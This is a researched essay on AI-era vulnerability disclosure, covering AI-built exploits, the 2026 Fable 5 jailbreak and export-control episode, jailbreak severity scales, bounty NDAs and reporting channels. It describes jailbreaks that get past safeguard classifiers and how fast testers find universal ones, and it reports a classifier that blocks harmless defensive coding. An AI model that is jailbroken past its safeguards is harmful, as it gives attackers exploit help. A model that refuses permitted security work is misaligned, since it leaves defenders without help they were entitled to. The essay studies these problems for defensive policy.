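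In 2026 Anthropic measured more directly how quickly AI models could turn patches into exploits. Its researchers gave Claude models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript code in web pages. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within about 40 minutes, and built eight working exploits in about twelve hours. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, built two.

The researchers also tested 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Although its source code is secret, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws in under six hours. It built exploits for eight that gave full control of the computer, at roughly $2,000 each, according to The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026). Microsoft had rated one of those eight as unlikely to be exploited.

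These are laboratory results from the company that makes the model, and a real attacker still has to find targets and get past other defences. Two investigations in late 2026 suggest that attackers are doing this too. In November, Google reported finding a server that compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at unpatched sites without a person approving each one. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out that Google didn't show that all the exploits worked.

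The other investigation, by the security company GreyNoise, concerned an AI-assisted attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker began work four days after the August advisory and broke into the first victim less than four hours later. GreyNoise identified 395 affected organisations in 48 countries. An office that had installed the fix within four days of the advisory would have escaped this attacker.

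Estimates that reduce everything to one average deserve more doubt. The Zero Day Clock website put the average time to exploit at under 20 hours in April 2026, but Help Net Security warned in *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) that the data might be less relevant than it looked.

The new speed supports Silvanovich's objection to withholding technical details after a patch. Defenders who want to check their own systems may have to work out the details from the patch or wait for the written report. *PoCEvolve* (2026) similarly warns that attackers may develop exploits before defenders receive enough information.

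### People who could have acted sooner

Makers of a flawed product usually choose whom to tell during an embargo, and they tend to begin with large companies they already work with. Smaller makers can be left uninformed, as some operating system developers and cloud companies were with Meltdown and Spectre. They then can't start repairs until the flaw becomes public, when attackers also start working on it.

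A published fix can leave users exposed when their software is built on someone else's. Linux developers publish a fix in the main version first, and phone makers and others then have to fit it into their own versions. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that this often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year because someone overlooked the fix. Throughout that time, attackers can read the fix and learn about a flaw that phone owners can't yet repair.

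An embargo that includes Linux distributors can help only if it lasts. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Other people had found the same type of flaw and published it within hours. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

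Administrators can sometimes protect themselves without a patch by switching off the vulnerable feature, blocking access to it from the internet or filtering suspicious requests. This could end their exposure in an afternoon, however long the maker takes to fix the flaw. But they can't do it if nobody tells them about the flaw, which was Littlefield's complaint about CERT in 1994.

But attackers can also learn where to look from a warning that names the feature. In May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a program for running websites, announced that a critical fix was coming and asked administrators to be ready. A team of researchers also prepared and had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch appeared, its members report in SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. They used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and a person had to step in when it got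 stuck. They estimate that an expert would have needed at least a couple of days without AI.

Drupal's advance notice was probably still worth giving, because administrators could plan to install the fix as soon as it came out. Without such notice, few organisations can test and install a change in 51 minutes. If an advisory also identifies a feature to switch off, administrators can do that more quickly than they can install the patch. Once the patch is out, a capable attacker can learn little from the advisory that they couldn't learn from the patch.

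Security companies need more detail than administrators do, because they write the filters that block an attack while customers wait to update. Securosis, a security research firm, argued in an old blog post that obscurity can delay less skilled attackers by a few weeks, but that these companies shouldn't have to take patches apart to learn what to block. The SharePoint attacks show the risk of telling security companies early.

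### One repairer or thousands

Restriction makes most sense when one organisation can repair the flaw for everyone. The security researcher Himanshu Anand found that anyone could get goods from an online store without paying. Customers had nothing to install, and publishing the flaw would mainly have invited theft. But the company told Anand that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, which suggests that even an organisation that can repair a flaw alone may need a deadline.

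Firefox also has one maker and updates itself on most people's computers. Anthropic chose it as close to the best case for defenders, especially since Mozilla had moved from monthly to weekly minor updates. But Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before users receive them. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of one fix going public, 18 days before Mozilla released the Firefox version containing that fix. Mozilla could remove much of that gap by publishing the fix and the update together, without keeping the flaw secret longer.

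Organisations that install updates themselves are much slower. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by The Hacker News, the median time to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully patched only 26 percent of these flaws. Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools argues in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that faster work by makers doesn't necessarily help, because it can give the same staff more patches to install.

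Routers, door locks and other devices can be even slower to repair, because somebody may have to visit each one and the owner may not know that an update exists. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that even critical systems stay unpatched for months or years after a fix comes out. Publishing a weakness won't speed up repairs by owners who never read advisories, and no embargo could last long enough for every device to be patched.

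### Which days to shorten

The earlier calculation covered only the time until the maker releases a patch. If attackers can work out a weakness from its patch within hours, the weakness is effectively public while owners install the patch, whatever the disclosure policy. The table below adds Verizon's 43 days to the earlier figures and uses 36 days for a public repair. It assumes that owners install patches equally quickly under secrecy and publication, though Ransbotham and Mitra's results suggest that publication may speed them up.

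| Situation | Expected days of exposure | If the maker is twice as fast | If owners are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to 20 holders | 46 | 44 | 24 |
| The same, but one rediscovery a month | 105 | 65 | 83 |
| Published at once | 79 | 61 | 58 |

Restriction is still better in the first situation, but by less than two to one, compared with twelve to one before the patch. There, a faster owner saves more than three weeks, while a faster maker saves only two days because attackers probably don't know about the flaw during the secret repair. The maker's speed matters most when rediscovery is common, as it may become with AI.

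Arora and his colleagues' result mainly shows that a maker works faster when it expects publication. A maker also works faster when it has enough engineers to meet the date. The law can add pressure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes makers mostly responsible for patching. India's national response team has instead told organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already using them. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners warned that such a short deadline could lead large organisations to rush out bad fixes.

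Owners patch their systems faster mainly when patching takes less work. Automatic updates help most. If an administrator can switch off the vulnerable feature, doing so protects the system while staff test the patch.

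## Whether jailbreaks of frontier AI models can be kept secret

A hotel has to wait for a technician to update its locks, but an AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once. This helps the company respond to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for a program that locks up a hospital's files. Many also add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that watches a model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks only a few.

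In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe gave an early argument that the case for disclosing software flaws might not carry over to AI. AI researchers had been borrowing ideas about publication from the long dispute over such disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, partly because the maker can usually write a patch. They thought AI researchers couldn't assume the same about their own work, because some of the harm it makes possible works through people and institutions, which are much harder to fix than a program. They were writing about research papers, before the public had chatbots to jailbreak, but jailbreaks raise the same question of how easily defenders can fix a weakness once it is disclosed.

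### Easy to block, impossible to cure

The researchers who extracted TETRA's secret ciphers had to take control of two processors inside a police radio. Someone looking for a jailbreak needs only an account with the AI company and can experiment in plain English.

Some jailbreaks also work on models from several companies. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from 0DIN, which pays people to report jailbreaks, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. A finder who tells only one developer may therefore leave the others exposed, just as Vanhoef would have left other manufacturers exposed if he had told only one of them about the Wi-Fi flaw he found.

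No developer knows how to prevent jailbreaks completely. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can be fairly sure that mistake is gone, but a model has no such line to correct. It learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains in the center's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the boundary between the two is always an approximation. Better examples can make it more accurate, but some dangerous requests will still end up on the wrong side.

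A developer can, however, block a jailbreak it knows about. It trains the classifier to recognise the technique and installs the new version on its own computers. Customers don't have to do anything, which avoids the 43 days that organisations typically take to fix a flaw under attack. Attackers also can't compare the old and new classifiers as they would compare two versions of a program, because neither leaves the company's computers. They can only send requests and see which ones the classifier blocks.

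Attempts to jailbreak a hosted model leave a record, so the developer can study them and close the attacker's account. An attacker looking for weaknesses in a program can avoid this by working on a private copy.

These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run a copy without the classifier, where the developer can't monitor it. The developer can release a safer version later but can't recall the copies people already have.

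### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the same model with much stronger safeguards, released for general use. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

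Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). It was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback.

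Amazon began calling officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies had also contacted them by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without further details.

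At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Export controls restrict who abroad may receive sensitive technology, and American rules can also treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

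Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he didn't describe the weakness. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had to work from a report that it believed was the basis of the order. If that account is right, the only organisation that could block the technique had to guess which one the government meant.

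Security professionals objected within days. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. AI Village helped draft the letter, according to its *On Fable and Export Controls*, and signed it on 14 June. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 people had signed by the next day, including staff at Nvidia, Google and Zoom. The signatories argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason while Chinese models were improving fast. Almost none of them had read Amazon's report, so their letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak, though it is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models.

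Members of Congress had the same difficulty. On 18 June, four of them, from both parties, asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind its decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

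On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Was it serious?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei had refused. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

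Anthropic described the same bypass as narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple flaws, all already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale.

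Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave a partly independent assessment of Amazon's paper. Anthropic had shown it to her privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had tested the models on code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she probably wasn't just repeating its view, because she later sharply criticised its response.

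Her reading and Anthropic's tests are fairly good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, and Sacks offered no test results to the contrary. But a technique may be able to do more than a demonstration of it shows. Officials may have worried that someone with more time could use it to reach abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but its tests can't rule out that others might have found a way to reach them later.

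The order may also have had other causes. According to Tom's Hardware, a source cited by the news outlet Semafor said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that he doubted the administration's motives because it had been openly hostile towards Anthropic.

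Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. If 1 percent of attempts got through at random, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic would probably notice 99 refused requests from one account, and it says the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations.

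Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she answered that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She argued that software flaws remain when a model refuses to look for them, and concluded that "security through obscurity is still not the answer."

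That objection is strong for flaws that attackers can find with another company's model, because the classifier then hinders only the people who would repair them. It's weaker for flaws that no other available model can find, because refusing to reveal those can give defenders time until a competitor's model can find them too.

### Five levels of severity

The dispute lasted more than two weeks partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that software companies spent two decades learning that they need a common measure of severity for a problem they can never fully solve. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

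The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one software flaw, it scores 0.
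- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters may increase the calculated level, for example if a technique can't be blocked soon or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not reduce it.

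A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging program that a huge number of other programs used. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, attackers would have gained a way into computers all over the world, and the rating would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is zero, because every security scanner already detects it and attackers gain nothing new.

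This is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first. It would also have given officials and Anthropic a specific question to argue about in June, which was whether Fable 5 had found anything that other models couldn't. But it's a poor measure of the total danger. Suppose three companies release weakly safeguarded models that can all find the same serious flaws. Each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new, because they could use the other two. All three jailbreaks then rate CJS-0, although the world is less safe than before the models came out.

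### When a quiet report scores zero

Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the full discoverability score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

These rules conflict when someone finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it privately. The technique should get the full score because it is easy to find, but zero because the reporter is keeping it quiet. Raters who choose zero assume that the reporter's silence controls who knows, but other people can find the weakness themselves, as with the hotel locks.

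The earlier exposure formula can test that assumption. Suppose 20 people know about a jailbreak, the invented leak rate is the same as before, and the developer takes 18 days to block the jailbreak, which is the time from the directive to the end of the controls on Fable 5.

| How often attackers rediscover the jailbreak | Expected days of exposure, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Once in five years | 0.1 |
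| Once a month | 4.5 |
| Once a week | 12 |
| Once a day | 17 |

A score of zero is about right in the first case. In the last case, the jailbreak is effectively public from the second day, and a low score could lead the developer to work on something else first. Raters could raise the level at their discretion, but the developer would be relying on someone to notice that the reporter's silence wasn't protecting anything.

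A jailbreak can also become public suddenly even when a trusted reporter finds it. Amazon took its findings privately to officials, but on 12 June Anthropic publicly summarised the technique to show how harmless it was. Moussouris gave more detail soon afterwards. The discoverability score would have gone from zero to full within about a day of the report reaching the government, because people had to describe the technique to argue about it.

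CNAS proposes a rating with four axes. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth, but extends to other subjects, such as biology. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation, or an extended task that the model carries out largely on its own. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the released information or behaviour is. Diffusion is how many people can "obtain or reproduce" the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to groups that share methods.

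Diffusion is the better axis for this purpose because its definition includes the word "reproduce". If a hundred groups could find the same jailbreak themselves, it scores as widely spread even if only one person has reported it. CNAS also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a finished prompt that anyone can copy, much as a description of EternalBlue would have been less dangerous than the program. But diffusion is harder to score, because a rater can't easily count the people capable of finding the same jailbreak.

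Developers could estimate how long a jailbreak would stay secret by giving a second team the same model, without telling it about the report, and recording how long it takes to find the technique or an equally useful one. If the team takes two days, nobody should score the jailbreak as a secret. CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce each reported attack and try it on models across the industry, and those agencies could run this experiment too.

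### Six hours or 1,700

The evidence on how quickly people find universal jailbreaks is mixed. According to CNAS, by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest safeguards over more than 1,700 hours and had found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. The next month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger method for finding jailbreaks in models whose internal workings the attacker can't see. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

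Fable 5's safeguards did better than GPT-5.5's, but Anthropic reported that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. On 30 June the company nevertheless said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Presumably AISI's technique didn't unlock a wide enough range of dangerous requests to count as universal.

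If testers found a universal jailbreak once every 570 hours on average, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours, so finding none in that time doesn't confidently rule out a rate that high. Ten people working full-time put in 570 hours in about a week and a half. An average tester may also be much slower than AISI's specialists, so one group's result isn't a safe estimate of the other's.

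The six hours are only one result for one model, and an attacker would need comparable skill. But a model with hundreds of millions of users will attract many people who look for jailbreaks out of curiosity, and together they may spend thousands of hours searching in the first week.

Some people looking for jailbreaks can start with old techniques. 0DIN tested Fable 5 on its first day and found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked, according to Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. People outside Anthropic therefore had ways past some of the new model's safeguards before anybody discovered anything new. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's defences had improved a great deal. However, 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding jailbreaks, and Hall's count doesn't measure how dangerous the 11 were.

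Public claims of success are harder to count because they can be disputed. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher said he had got past Fable 5's safeguards soon after the launch. Anthropic replied that some of his examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

None of these results measures how often two people find the same jailbreak. If there are thousands of possible jailbreaks, two people will rarely find the same one, as Rescorla argued about software flaws, and the one a reporter found may stay secret for a long time. But a large supply also makes secrecy less useful, because an attacker can use any other jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities. The discoverability score should therefore depend on how soon an attacker could find any equally useful technique.

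Keeping a narrow jailbreak secret for the days or weeks it takes to block can be worthwhile. Secrecy holds back people who would copy a published prompt but couldn't find one themselves, and the developer loses nothing by delaying publication as long as it is working on the block. A universal jailbreak that specialists can find in six hours needs a much faster response, because capable attackers may find one just as quickly.

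When a model's weights are public, the developer can keep a jailbreak out of the news and fix the next version, but can't block the jailbreak in existing copies, which remain vulnerable for as long as people run them. Secrecy is then the only protection, but anyone with a copy can look for the same jailbreak independently.

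## Who is told about weaknesses in AI models, and who gets access

A developer can't block a jailbreak it doesn't know about, but someone who has got a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon may struggle to find anyone to tell. Many AI companies have no official way to receive such a report, and posting the prompt online would make it available to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for these reports, but the finder must first sign a non-disclosure agreement, and neither company's published terms give a date when the confidentiality requirement ends.

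### Bounties with no end date

Both companies are looking for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, made the model answer all five of the company's biosafety questions without triggering its moderation system. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this temporary program into an ongoing private one, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward.

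The table lists these bounties alongside the other channels that *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described in August.

| Channel | Who may report | Top reward | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Applicants it accepts | $50,000 | No date given |
| Anthropic, biology | Applicants it accepts | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
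| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Nobody, since their programmes exclude jailbreaks | None | No agreement to sign |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not discuss any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or the test questions, the classifiers or the other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

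In this arrangement, only the finder has promised to keep the weakness secret, so Anthropic alone decides whether customers ever learn that someone got past the safeguards. An embargo, by contrast, binds both sides and eventually ends.

The companies have reasons for confidentiality. In an assessment of its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the most important threat it considered was a highly effective universal jailbreak becoming public, because people who couldn't find one themselves could then get persistent help from the model. The programme gives participants a list of harmful biological questions and access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers running. Publishing the list would help people tune their prompts to the test.

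Even after a fix, a variation on the prompt may still work. There is also a reason to stay silent for longer about biology than about software: nobody can patch a recipe for a weapon, whereas a software exploit loses most of its value once everybody has installed the patch.

These are good reasons to keep a working prompt and the model's answers secret for a long time, but much weaker reasons to stop someone who found a universal jailbreak from saying, a year after the fix, that it existed and that the company took three weeks to block it.

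### The case against permanent silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make roughly that argument. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow the finder to describe the work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also allow the finder to tell governments and other affected developers. Both have a stake in this. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, has had reports ignored, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

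The exception for other developers matters most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, neither NDA clearly permits the finder to tell a second company. If a jailbreak works on four developers' models, the finder may tell only one of them, and that developer may block it within 18 days. If attackers rediscover such a jailbreak about once a month on average, they have a 95 percent chance of finding it within 90 days, when the other three developers may still not know about it.

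They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often against criteria that outsiders can't see. A company that boasts of its safeguards has an incentive to call a jailbreak minor, and someone who finds one and disagrees with the grade can't show it to anyone else. They propose a published grading scale and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks partly meets the first proposal, but it doesn't cover biology.

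One of the two worked on research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Reporting is unlikely to eliminate that many unless one report lets a developer block a whole family of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a family from a few examples.

The bounties could also show how often two people find the same jailbreak, which public tests haven't shown. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scheme promised its full reward only to the first person to clear all five questions, and Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that are new to it, so each company must decide whether a report is a duplicate. The companies could publish a yearly count of duplicates without revealing any prompts, and the count would show whether keeping a jailbreak secret delays attackers by days or by months.

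### An open channel, and none at all

Anthropic accepts reports on easier terms in its programme for Fable 5, which began after US export controls forced the model offline in June. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once Anthropic has agreed to the timing, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic also promised to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

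Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the channel for hacking is open and the one for biology is closed. The timing supports them, though the lasting danger of a biological recipe could also explain some of the difference. The open programme pays nothing, which is a gap because Anthropic had earlier written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

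Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but get no acknowledgement and have nowhere to describe the method. A separate form for reporting illegal content carries a warning that reports may not lead to action. Google may be right that there is no quick fix for jailbreaks in general, but its engineers can't block a particular jailbreak they haven't heard about.

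SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes problems with its models from its bounty programme and gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a record that the company knew of a danger could later help a victim prove negligence. That is plausible, but an understaffed inbox would also explain the automatic reply. Whatever the cause, the company doesn't repair the weakness, and if a responsible finder keeps quiet, secrecy is the only protection left.

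### One report for every company

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, had identified much of this problem a year earlier. They wrote that the AI field had no culture of reporting flaws, few places to report them, and no legal protection for outside testers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) compared their proposed remedy to "white-hat" hacking, in which people break into systems to help the owners.

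The bounties have since partly removed the second obstacle. The third remains, because trying to extract dangerous answers usually breaks the company's terms of use, and legal protection for security research may not help if the company's security policy excludes jailbreaks. The two critiques differ mainly in emphasis. Longpre and his colleagues worried that there were too few channels for reporting flaws of every kind, from leaked private data to harmful answers, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that the channels for the most dangerous flaws now require silence with no set end date.

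Some of the same researchers then built a common reporting form, *FLARE-AI* (2026), drawing on a study of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Someone who finds a flaw answers one set of questions, and the software is designed to send the report to every organisation that needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI on 1 July and, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

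Someone who finds a weakness in an AI model can report it to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff and a sister team for AI incidents review each report and, if it deserves action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a notice.

This route would fix two problems with the bounties, because CERT/CC can tell every affected company and normally publishes by a deadline. It could leave the prompt out of its notice and report, for example, that a technique defeats the safeguards of four named models and that two developers have blocked it. But CERT/CC can't make developers answer its messages, so a company that has ignored an emailed report could ignore CERT/CC too.

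AI companies can also tell one another about weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement for its members to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In principle, a bounty report to one member could protect the others while the finder stayed bound by the NDA. Developers outside the Forum don't benefit, and outsiders can't tell how much the members share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the agreement is used.

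### Gold Eagle

The American government has also built a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. Section 2(d) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June that doesn't mention jailbreaks, gave officials 30 days to form it with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and set priorities for distributing patches.

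A flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's software therefore belongs in the clearinghouse, but a prompt that makes the model attack the bank may not. Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and, separately, to take part in the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. Officials wouldn't say which companies were involved (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). They also hadn't said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

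The arrangements became clearer over the summer. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) as the managers of Gold Eagle, which removes duplicate reports and discloses flaws through VINCE, a web platform built by Carnegie Mellon. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can report a flaw there, anonymously if they wish, and the flaw and its suggested fix are to be published later.

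On 17 September CISA moved its vulnerability reporting to a new version of VINCE that it manages itself, and began transferring active cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). At the end of October, CISA official Jay Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which AI would sort as they arrived. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he added that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he wanted proof of harm before telling anyone to act.

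Gazlay was describing preparations, so his figure doesn't show how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to repair. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful because open-source projects already have far more reports than they can handle.

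A store of hundreds of thousands of unrepaired flaws would also be a very attractive target for spies. The earlier leak calculations assumed that each holder might give away one secret, but an intruder with full access to such a database could take all of them. Gold Eagle needs compartments at least as much as any ministry does, so that someone working on hospital software can't read reports about power stations.

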